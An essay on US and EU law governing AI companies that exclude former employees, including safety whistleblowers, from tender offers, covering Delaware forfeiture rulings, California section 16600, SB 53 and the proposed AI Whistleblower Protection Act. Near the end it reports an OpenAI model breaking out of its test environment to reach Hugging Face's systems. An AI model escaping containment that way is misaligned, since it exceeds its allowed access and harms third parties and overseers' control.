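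Potter Anderson's *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge, No. 110, 2024 (Del. 2024) (Seitz, C.J.)* explains that the Delaware Supreme Court held that the clause needed no review for reasonableness, even though LKQ wanted back money it had already let Rutledge receive. LKQ sought the proceeds of several stock sales over many years, according to Justia's *LKQ Corporation v. Rutledge, No. 23-2330 (7th Cir. 2024)* (2024). On the Delaware court's reasoning, an AI company could write a contract that makes a researcher return the money from past tender offers if she joins a rival.

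The court's view that forfeiture leaves people free to compete is hard to accept when the stock is most of someone's wealth. A researcher who would lose $2 million by changing jobs may stay as surely as if a judge had ordered her to. The better argument for the rule is that she agreed to the condition when she accepted the stock, and that companies might grant less stock if courts refused to enforce such terms.

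The rule has limits. Courts skip the reasonableness review only if the employee left voluntarily, according to Mayer Brown (2025), so a dismissed employee may be able to demand it. *Cantor* made exceptions for unconscionable terms, bad faith and other extraordinary circumstances, as Gotko and Reindel note in *In Reversal, Delaware Supreme Court Enforces “Forfeiture for Competition” Conditions in LPA*. The court in *LKQ* did not rule out reviewing some extreme clauses for reasonableness, according to the National Law Review's *The Delaware Supreme Court Suggests that Some Forfeiture-for-Competition Provisions May be Reviewed* (2025).

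A Delaware judge who would let a company take the researcher's shares would presumably also let it exclude her from a sale, since she would lose less. The researcher might point out that Rutledge had to wait only nine months, whereas a ban from tender offers could last for as long as she works for a rival and the company stays private. But she would still own her stock, and a court might not consider the ban extreme.

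### California's rule on penalties

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule to lost benefits in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965). After Muggill retired, the company stopped his pension because he went to work for a competitor. Although the pension plan did not forbid him to take the job, the court voided the term that ended his pension because section 16600 covers penalties for competing as well as outright bans. On similar facts, a Delaware court today would probably rule for the company.

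In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the same court refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. Edwards, a tax manager, had promised not to serve certain clients for 18 months after leaving the accounting firm. The court voided the promise even though he could still have worked for many others. Since 2024, section 16600 has required courts to read it broadly, in line with *Edwards*, and to void employment non-competes however narrowly they are written.

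Section 16600.5, which also took effect in 2024, makes it illegal for a company to try to enforce a void restraint, no matter where or when the employee signed the contract. Former employees can sue for damages or a court order, and the company must pay their legal fees if they win.

*Muggill* left companies one possible defence. The court said a penalty might be valid if the employer needed it to protect trade secrets, and *Edwards* did not settle whether that exception exists. A company could say that it excludes people who work for rivals only to keep them from reading the offer documents, but that argument would be weak if the company gave them no other way to sell.

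### Which state's law applies

Rutledge's dispute with LKQ shows how much the choice of law can matter. The federal courts threw out his separate non-compete under Illinois law but looked to Delaware law for his RSU agreements. Under Delaware law, he could owe the company money for taking a job that the non-compete could not stop him from taking.

Suppose the researcher's stock agreement says Delaware law governs it. Courts usually respect such a choice, but many won't if applying the chosen law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute and whose law would otherwise apply. The researcher lives in California and earned her shares there, and California courts have long treated section 16600 as fundamental policy.

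Section 925 of California's Labor Code may give her a second route. An employee who mainly lives and works in the state can cancel a term that imposes another state's law or courts if her employer made it a condition of employment and it would deprive her of California's protection. The company might reply that the stock was optional and not a condition of her job.

Section 925 doesn't protect people whose own lawyers negotiated the choice of law or court. The most sought-after AI researchers are the most likely to hire a lawyer to negotiate their pay, so they may have less protection than junior colleagues who signed the standard form.

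Delaware courts have sometimes deferred to California law. In *Ascension Insurance Holdings v. Underwood* (2015), a California employee had signed a non-compete as part of an agreement to invest in his employer's parent company. The agreement specified Delaware law, but the Delaware judge applied California's and refused to enforce the non-compete. Three years later, in *NuVasive v. Miles*, the same court upheld a choice of Delaware law because a lawyer had represented the executive.

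Both cases concerned promises not to compete and were decided before *Cantor*. A Delaware judge might now say that a forfeiture clause, or a ban from tender offers, conflicts less with California's policy, since the employee can still take the job. *Muggill* is a strong argument against that view, because California's highest court held there that the policy covers financial penalties. Still, the researcher would much rather argue her case in California than in Delaware.

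### The federal ban that never took effect

In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI put former employees who worked at competitors in a separate group of sellers. The report cited a new federal rule that seemed likely to settle whether this was legal. That April, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had voted to ban non-competes at for-profit companies nationwide, including any agreement that "penalizes a worker" for joining a competitor. One lawyer told CNBC that there was a plausible argument for a lawsuit over OpenAI's treatment of these former employees.

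The ban never took effect. A federal court in Texas blocked it nationwide on 20 August 2024, about two weeks before it was due to start. The FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals in September 2025 and removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026, according to an FTC timeline. The agency can still challenge individual non-competes as unfair competition, although a researcher can't bring such a case herself. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons 2024 Non-Compete Rule, Signals Priority in Non-Compete Enforcement Actions* reports that the agency has said it will bring these challenges.

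Critics of OpenAI can therefore no longer rely on the FTC's ban. The lawyers who spoke to CNBC thought the company's practice could be a problem especially in California. That part of their criticism still stands because section 16600 never depended on the FTC.

### Losing shares and losing a chance to sell

The researcher still has all 50,000 shares and has lost only an opportunity to sell some of them. If the company had instead cancelled her shares because she joined a rival, *Muggill* would give her a strong case under California law, since she had earned the stock, as Muggill had earned his pension.

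| What the company does | Delaware law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels her shares under a clause against joining rivals | Probably allowed if she resigned | Probably void |
| Bars her from tender offers under such a clause | Probably allowed | Undecided, but arguably a void penalty |
| Leaves her out under a general discretion | Probably allowed unless it acts in bad faith | Undecided, and harder for her to prove |

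The company would say that it never promised the former employee a tender offer, and that she would have had no complaint if it had held none. On this view, it has declined to do her a favour rather than punished her. It might add that the stock agreement is a contract between a business and an investor. The California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints in business contracts are void only if unreasonable, a much easier test for a company to pass than the one in *Edwards*.

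The researcher answers that the company itself forbids her to sell elsewhere. Its transfer restriction blocked other buyers, and the company then refused to let her sell to the buyer it had arranged, solely because of where she works. A colleague who left on the same day to teach at a university can sell $400,000 of stock under a 20% limit, while she can sell nothing. She also argues that because she received her shares as pay, a court should treat the agreement as part of her employment.

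Her argument seems the stronger one under California law. The decision in *Muggill* rested on the employer's attempt to penalize a former worker for competing, and losing access to cash for years harms her even if she eventually gets it. But a judge could reasonably limit *Muggill* to benefits that an employee has a right to receive, and no published decision appears to settle whether access to a tender offer is such a benefit.

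If a company has a written rule excluding people who work at competitors, the rule is enough to prove why it excluded a former employee. If the company instead leaves her off the list using its general discretion, she has to show that her new job was the reason, probably by finding out who else it left out. If she had also reported a danger, the company might have excluded her for that instead, and whistleblower statutes might protect her.

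Even a shareholder with a good claim may recover little. She loses $200,000 on the 10,000 shares she could have sold if the price halves before her next chance to sell, but if it doubles, the company will say that excluding her did no harm. Before the offer closes, she could ask a judge to make the company include her, but under the SEC's new order she may have only ten business days, and the company has no duty to tell her that the offer has begun.

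These obstacles may partly explain the lack of rulings. Many disputes also end in private settlements or in arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind later courts. SpaceX requires everyone in its stock plan to use arbitration. OpenAI stopped treating people at competitors separately before any court had to decide whether the practice was legal.

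## When is exclusion unlawful retaliation against someone who reports a danger?

A private company can leave a former employee out of a tender offer for almost any reason, but whistleblower laws forbid a few. Suppose the engineer with 50,000 vested shares reported that her company had cut its safety tests short before it released a model. Some months after she left, the company invites its other former employees to sell at $40 a share but doesn't invite her, so she misses the chance to sell 10,000 shares for $400,000.

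To win a retaliation case, a former employee needs a law that covers both people who have left and the kind of report she made. She must also convince a court that losing a chance to sell shares counts as retaliation and that she was excluded because of her report. No published decision appears to address exclusion from a tender offer, so the best guides are the wording of the statutes and rulings about bad references, suspensions and lawsuits.

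### Reporting before or after leaving

Many whistleblower laws protect an "employee" without making clear whether the word includes someone who has left. The US Supreme Court addressed this question in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a case about Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination at work. After Shell fired Charles Robinson, he filed a discrimination charge. He later alleged that Shell had given him a bad reference in revenge. The court unanimously held that Title VII's ban on retaliation covers former employees. Otherwise, a company could freely punish people for complaining about their own dismissal.

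Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether this reasoning extends to the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), a campus director resigned and agreed not to complain to regulators about her college. She then complained to its accreditor, and the college sued her. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several nearby states, ruled that the Act did not protect her. It reasoned that the Act lists forms of retaliation, such as discharge, demotion and suspension, that an employer can use only against current employees.

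The Sixth Circuit took the opposite view in *Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021). David Felten had accused his hospital of paying kickbacks, and he said it blacklisted him after firing him. Two of the three judges held that the Act protects former employees, partly because it provides for reinstatement, which makes sense only for someone who has lost a job.

| Case | When the person reported | What the employer allegedly did later | Did the law cover a former employee? |
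|---|---|---|---|
| *Robinson* | After Shell fired him | Gave him a bad reference | Yes |
| *Potts* | After she resigned | Sued her | No |
| *Felten* | While he still worked there | Blacklisted him | Yes |

The engineer has the strongest claim if she reported the shortened tests while still employed, as Felten did. If she first reported them after leaving, *Robinson* supports her, but it concerns a law with broader wording, and *Potts* weighs against her. Yet people who fear for their jobs have good reason to leave before reporting a danger.

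### When a lost chance to sell counts

The Supreme Court set the usual test for retaliation in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), another Title VII case. Sheila White drove a forklift for a railway and complained of sexual harassment. The railway moved her to harder work on the tracks and later suspended her without pay for 37 days. The court held that retaliation includes anything that might well have dissuaded a reasonable worker from complaining.

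Losing the chance to sell $400,000 of stock would surely dissuade many people from reporting a danger. The railway eventually gave White her back pay, but the court still found that she had suffered real harm, because many workers would struggle through a month without wages. By the same reasoning, a later rise in the price of the shares the engineer still owns wouldn't excuse the exclusion, though it could reduce what the company owes her.

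The company has a better argument under laws narrower than Title VII. The False Claims Act and the main securities statutes ban discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment". The company could argue that a tender offer is a deal with its shareholders, not a term of employment. The engineer could reply, like the researcher who joined a rival, that the stock was part of her pay and she had no other way to sell it.

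Courts have sometimes read these words broadly. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit applied the *Burlington Northern* test to Halliburton, which had revealed a whistleblower's name to his colleagues but had not cut his pay or rank. He still worked there at the time, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a former employee.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bans retaliation against employees who report violations of the law. It covers reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. The section also applies if the employer believes that she may report something, which could help someone the company excludes as a precaution.

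Section 1102.5's protection for former employees is doubtful. The Labor Code defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer", as CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes it. Section 1102.5 mentions "former employment" only to stop an employer from punishing someone for a report she made in an earlier job. That clause would help the engineer if her new employer held her report against her, but it doesn't clearly bind the company she left.

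She must also show an "adverse employment action", which Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court Approves Retaliation Protection For Private Police Report* lists as an element of a claim. As under federal law, this raises a dispute over whether a share sale has anything to do with employment.

The rules on proof are much more favourable to her. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that an employee need only show that retaliation was a contributing factor in the employer's action, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022). The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, as SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* explains. That standard is considerably higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a party need only show that its claim is more likely than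 not to be true.

In a tender offer, the list of invited sellers could be unusually good evidence of retaliation. If the company invited 400 former employees and left out only the engineer and two other people who had contacted regulators, it would have trouble finding an innocent explanation. If it excluded everyone who had left, the list would not help show that it excluded her because of her report.

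California also presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). This presumption would often not help an employee excluded from a tender offer, because a company that runs one sale a year may not have a chance to exclude her until long after the 90 days have passed.

Section 1102.5 also doesn't stop an employer from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company may well describe its test results as trade secrets. The civil penalty is at most $10,000 for each violation, which is 2.5% of the $400,000 sale. She can also sue for damages, which could be far larger.

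### SB 53 and the people it covers

Cutting safety tests short may be dangerous without breaking any law. California partly addressed this problem with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers that month, although newer models have probably added others.

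SB 53 helps every employee indirectly by creating new legal duties for companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the engineer's company promised full tests in its plan and then skipped some, it broke the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports this to the state. LawAI also notes that staff can report misleading statements about the plan or a failure to tell the authorities about a serious incident.

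If the company promised no particular tests, she has to rely on a second protection, which covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company broke no law. But this protection applies only to covered employees, whom the Act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says late amendments narrowed the group.

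A court could read this definition broadly or narrowly. LawAI suggests that it might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who builds training software and happens to notice the missing tests may fall outside it. The definition generally excludes contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models.

The danger must also involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI points out that the Act doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person tells a model to carry out, however large. An engineer could easily be right that a model is dangerous but be unable to show that the danger meets this definition.

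The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5, and a covered employee can ask a judge for a temporary order before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order, according to FindLaw's text. The judge could perhaps order the company to let her into the sale, or to set aside room for her shares, before the offer closes.

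SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A company would therefore probably break the law if it made a covered employee promise not to report dangers to the state's attorney general as a condition of selling her shares. But, as with section 1102.5, it is unclear whether the Act protects former employees. A former employee has a fair argument if she was a covered employee when she reported the danger, and a much weaker one if she reported it only after leaving.

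### Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley

Federal securities law protects people who report fraud on investors, so a warning about safety qualifies only if it also concerns what the company told investors. Suppose the engineer's company raised money by assuring investors that it fully tested every model. Her report about the shortened tests might expose securities fraud. If the company had told investors nothing about its tests, it would be much harder for her to show that these laws protect her report.

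The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation by private companies as well as listed ones. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), however, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had reported suspected breaches to senior management but not to the SEC before the company fired him.

An engineer who told only her managers and the board about the tests would therefore have no Dodd-Frank claim, because she would need to have contacted the SEC before the company excluded her. Even then, she would have to overcome the reasoning in *Potts*, because Dodd-Frank refers to the terms of employment in much the same words as the False Claims Act. Dodd-Frank also doesn't set an easier burden of proof for employees, and appeals courts have allowed companies to send these claims to private arbitration.

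The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is more favorable to employees. It protects reports to a supervisor, and the Labor Department's rules count former employees as employees. The employee must show only that her report contributed to the company's action against her. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she doesn't have to prove the company meant to retaliate. The Act also voids agreements made in advance to arbitrate these disputes, so SpaceX couldn't use its stock plan to keep such a case out of court.

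But Sarbanes-Oxley mainly applies to companies with publicly registered stock. It began to apply to SpaceX in June 2026 and to Anthropic in November, when their former employees were about to gain a public market for their shares. OpenAI's former staff still depend on company-run sales, but they will have to wait for the Act's protection until OpenAI lists. The Act could still help a whistleblower at a listed company if the company cancelled her options or delayed the release of her shares from a lock-up.

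Courts and officials have often read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act narrowly. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to include subsidiaries. The Supreme Court later extended it to employees of public companies' contractors, so an OpenAI employee might argue that the Act protects her because OpenAI supplies Microsoft. That argument looks weak because the contractors in the Supreme Court case managed mutual funds that had no employees of their own.

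### Exit papers and the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids any action to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An action can violate the rule even if nobody has suffered retaliation. The rule protects anyone who might contact the SEC, so it covers former employees.

In September 2023 the SEC enforced the rule against Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska (SEC, 2023). Monolith's separation agreements required some departing employees to give up any whistleblower award. The SEC typically pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, so giving up an award removes a large incentive to report.

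Monolith's agreement allowed people to take part in government investigations and, according to the clause quoted by The National Law Review, took away only their right to receive money from those investigations. The SEC still treated the waiver as an obstacle to reporting. Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings and told the former employees that they could accept awards.

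Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* describes this as the SEC's first such case against a private company outside the brokerage and investment advice businesses. Twenty-two former employees had signed the agreements, so the penalty was about $10,000 per person. That amount would be negligible for an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though the publicity might matter more.

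The rule would apply most directly if a company threatened to exclude people from tender offers unless they signed a similar waiver, because the threat would pressure them to accept an unlawful term. It is less certain that the SEC would treat a silent exclusion as an attempt to impede anyone. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so the engineer couldn't use it to sue for the $400,000.

### The complaint about OpenAI

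In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company under the same rule. Their letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each improper one.

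OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure papers. If the allegations were accurate, the waiver closely resembled Monolith's, and the consent requirement was arguably worse because it restricted reporting itself rather than only the reward for reporting.

No SEC penalty or other outcome appears to be public. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential and can close one without an announcement, so the lack of a public outcome doesn't show that it cleared OpenAI. The complaint concerned what people had to sign, so a finding against OpenAI wouldn't have settled whether the company could exclude someone from a share sale for reporting a danger.

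### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The clearest US protection for the engineer is in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Congress has not passed. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would ban discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which would avoid much of the dispute between *Potts* and *Felten*. It would also ban threats, so it could apply to exit papers as well as to the exclusion itself.

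The bill protects reports of breaches of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting needs only to reasonably believe that she is describing one of these problems. She can report it to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act.

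This is much broader than SB 53. The engineer wouldn't have to belong to a safety team or predict more than 50 deaths, and the company needn't have broken any law. But Gitau and colleagues object to the words about an appropriate response. The company could say it responded, for example by holding a meeting about the missing tests, and the engineer might then have to prove the response was inadequate. They say no comparable federal law includes this requirement.

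Under the bill, she would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She would have to show that her report contributed to her exclusion, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it had another reason.

The bill gives an excluded whistleblower up to six years to bring a court case, or three from when she learns the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten. But she must first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures taken from an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days, and the bill doesn't clearly replace that limit. Someone who learned of a tender offer from a newspaper four months after it closed might already be too late.

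If she won, the bill would entitle her to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages including legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. Reinstatement and back pay do little for someone who resigned and doesn't want her job back. Compensatory damages could cover her loss if the share price fell after the tender offer. The provision for other appropriate remedies might allow an order requiring the company to let her sell on the terms it gave everyone else.

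The bill's remedies don't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let someone recover vested stock that a company had taken, but they warn that courts treat claims about equity as speculative. The engineer's claim is more unusual, since the company hasn't taken her stock. Congress could make the bill clearer by naming equity in the text, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

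Under the bill, an employee couldn't waive these rights by contract, and a company couldn't force her into arbitration first. Neither a general release in a separation agreement nor an arbitration clause like SpaceX's would therefore stop her from suing. But the bill doesn't directly forbid companies to ask for such promises, and an employee who doesn't know that her promise is unenforceable may keep it anyway.

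### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*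 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which may help a bill with this much Democratic support.

Congress is also considering three broader bills on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Kyler (2026) writes in a newspaper column, *Legislation to control AI is promising*, that the FRONTIER Act would require AI companies to adopt whistleblower protections, but gives no details of those protections. It is unclear whether the other two bills contain similar clauses, or whether any of the three would cover a former employee's stock.

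All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would at least give people an obvious place to report a danger. None would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so California's protections would remain in force.

Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections for AI staff, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules. New York's general whistleblower law has covered former employees and independent contractors since 2022, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who worked in a company's New York office might therefore have a better claim than a colleague in San Francisco.

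### The European comparison

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who used to work for a company and, separately, shareholders. The engineer would qualify on both grounds if she had worked in, say, the company's Dublin office. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, so the details vary.

The directive defines retaliation as any direct or indirect act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm. Failing to invite someone to a share sale is an omission, and the directive lists financial loss among its examples of retaliation. The company could still argue that a sale of its US parent's stock isn't work-related, but this definition is more favorable to the engineer than the American wording.

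She would also have less to prove. Once she showed that she had made a protected report and suffered harm, the court would presume retaliation, and the company would have to prove that it had a proper reason for excluding her. Under California law, by contrast, she must first produce evidence connecting the exclusion to her report.

This difference matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and it could be even harder to establish why a company excluded a shareholder from a tender offer.

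The directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. They must normally have reported the problem to the authorities first and received no adequate response within the time limit, usually three months. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Shortened safety tests might well break that rule. Someone who reported a danger that the AI Act permits would be protected only if national law went further than the directive.

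### What remains unprotected

The table applies each law to the engineer's exclusion.

| Law | Covers people who have left? | Reports it protects | Does exclusion count? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Unclear | Breaches of law, reported to officials or inside the company | Undecided | She shows that her report contributed; the company needs clear and convincing evidence of another reason |
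| SB 53 | Unclear | Catastrophic risks, reported by safety staff to officials or inside the company | Undecided | Same as section 1102.5 |
| Dodd-Frank | Unclear | Securities breaches, reported to the SEC | Undecided | She proves that her report caused the exclusion |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, under Labor Department rules | Fraud on investors, mainly at listed companies | Undecided | Same as section 1102.5 |
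| Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Contact with the SEC about securities breaches | Only if it impedes such contact | The SEC proves the breach; she can't sue |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and neglected dangers | Probably | Same as section 1102.5 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Breaches of EU law in certain fields, sometimes to the press | Probably | She shows a report and harm; the company must justify the exclusion |

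Someone who has not yet reported anything has little protection under these laws. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later. If a company excluded someone for such a refusal, that person would struggle to identify a report that the company was punishing. Section 1102.5 might help if the company feared the person would go to the authorities, and Rule 21F-17 might apply if the papers restricted contact with the SEC.

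Gitau and colleagues point out that even the proposed federal Act may not cover researchers at independent evaluation organisations, because they often have no contract of their own with the AI company whose model they test. Few of these researchers hold stock that the company gave them as pay, but a former employee who becomes an outside tester could. If she reported something she found in her new job, the company might argue that her old employment was irrelevant.

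The largest gap in protection is for a former employee who tells a newspaper about a practice that is dangerous but legal. Neither California statute protects reports to the press, and neither does the proposed federal Act. The securities laws don't help her if the company told investors the truth. An American company could openly tell her that it had left her out of the tender offer because of her interview, and she would still have no claim under any of the US laws in the table. Even in the EU, she would generally need to point to a breach of the law.

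## What would a rule of equal access for good-faith reporters have to say?

A good-faith reporter reports a danger or breach that she reasonably believes is real, even if she turns out to be wrong. An equal-access rule would let her sell her shares on the same terms as other holders. A legislature could enact the rule, or a company could write it into its stock agreements. No AI company or government appears to have adopted a complete version, but several people have proposed parts of one since 2024.

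### Proposals since 2024

Kelsey Piper made the most specific demand, writing in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI should commit to "not excluding anyone from selling their equity" for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. This would protect someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign before he knew what he wanted to say. But it covers only outright exclusion, so OpenAI could have kept that promise and still given critics a lower sales limit or a later sale date.

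Two weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which asked AI companies to accept four principles. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Under the first principle, a company would not ban criticism about risks or retaliate for it "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" is useful because it covers delaying or limiting an employee's share sales as well as banning them. But a company could answer that only the shares have vested, and that a chance to sell them is a new benefit it may give to whomever it likes.

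OpenAI's new policy that June instead gave all sellers the same limit, including advisers and employees, according to CNBC. What a seller had said about the company made no difference. As a model for other companies, the policy has two weaknesses. Current staff still sell first in a cutback, and OpenAI could later change the policy.

In a letter of 22 July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Sam Altman to remove any term that OpenAI could use to penalise public critics, such as the power to block sales in tender offers. If OpenAI refused, they wanted to know what would stop it from using such terms to discourage whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but this did not answer the question about blocked sales.

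More recent proposals deal mainly with equity that a company takes away. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to count "equity or equity-like compensation" in the double back pay that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would award. Sayidali and colleagues come closer to the problem of share sales, writing that company-controlled tender offers give AI companies enormous leverage. They ask for one sentence that would expressly make equity clawbacks a form of retaliation, and they find it unclear whether the current bills cover even clawbacks. The bills they reviewed include a nearly identical version of the Act that Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

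An engineer who keeps all her shares but can't sell them has not suffered a clawback. A provision about clawbacks alone would therefore not cover the threat OpenAI adopted when it stopped threatening to cancel people's units, which was to exclude them from share sales. Congress could fix this by adding a few words about such exclusion.

### The people it covers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover nearly everyone who receives stock as pay, including people who have left. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws, recommends covering more people, including board members, consultants, job applicants and outside safety testers. It also recommends protecting people who help a whistleblower, people the company suspects of being one, and a whistleblower's close relatives and colleagues if punishing them would deter her from reporting.

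A rule about share sales can leave out job applicants, who rarely own the company's stock. It has more reason than usual to cover relatives, because shares often move within a family. An engineer may have put hers in a family trust or given some to her husband in a divorce. If the rule protected only her, the company could refuse to let the trust sell, so the rule should protect whoever now holds the shares she earned.

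The rule also needs to protect people who haven't reported anything yet. If protection began only with a report, a company could still exclude someone for refusing to promise silence, as OpenAI threatened to do. The rule should also state that it covers reports people make after they leave, to avoid repeating the disagreement in *Potts* and *Felten* over who counts as an employee.

### Which reports count

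Many AI dangers involve no violation of law, so a rule that covers only reports of violations would miss them. LawAI's comments (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, and Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted it for three decades. A company or legislature that borrows it can therefore know fairly well what it means.

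California's SB 53 sets a much higher bar for dangers, at mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* objects that this leaves out harms such as biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. Biased hiring might not count as a danger to safety under LawAI's wording either, but it often breaks discrimination law. The rule should therefore protect reports of lawbreaking as well as danger.

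A recent incident shows how much the wording matters. Sayidali and colleagues recount that during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had warned of this beforehand, she might not have been able to predict 50 deaths or name a law that OpenAI was breaking. But she could have described a particular weakness and what the model might do with it, which would probably be specific enough.

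Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could wipe out humanity is about a far greater danger, but a court might find it not specific enough. The first principle of the Right to Warn letter would protect him, because it covers any "risk-related" criticism. A company can easily promise that much, but legislators may hesitate to write such a loose term into a law that carries penalties.

### Officials, managers and journalists

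The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report concerns to officials or inside the company, but not those who go to the press. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, argues that a law broad enough to include breaches of a company's own procedures would cover many of the concerns employees have taken to journalists, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni. The bill as introduced isn't that broad. It would protect an employee who reported rushed testing only if she reasonably believed that the testing broke federal law or that the company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger.

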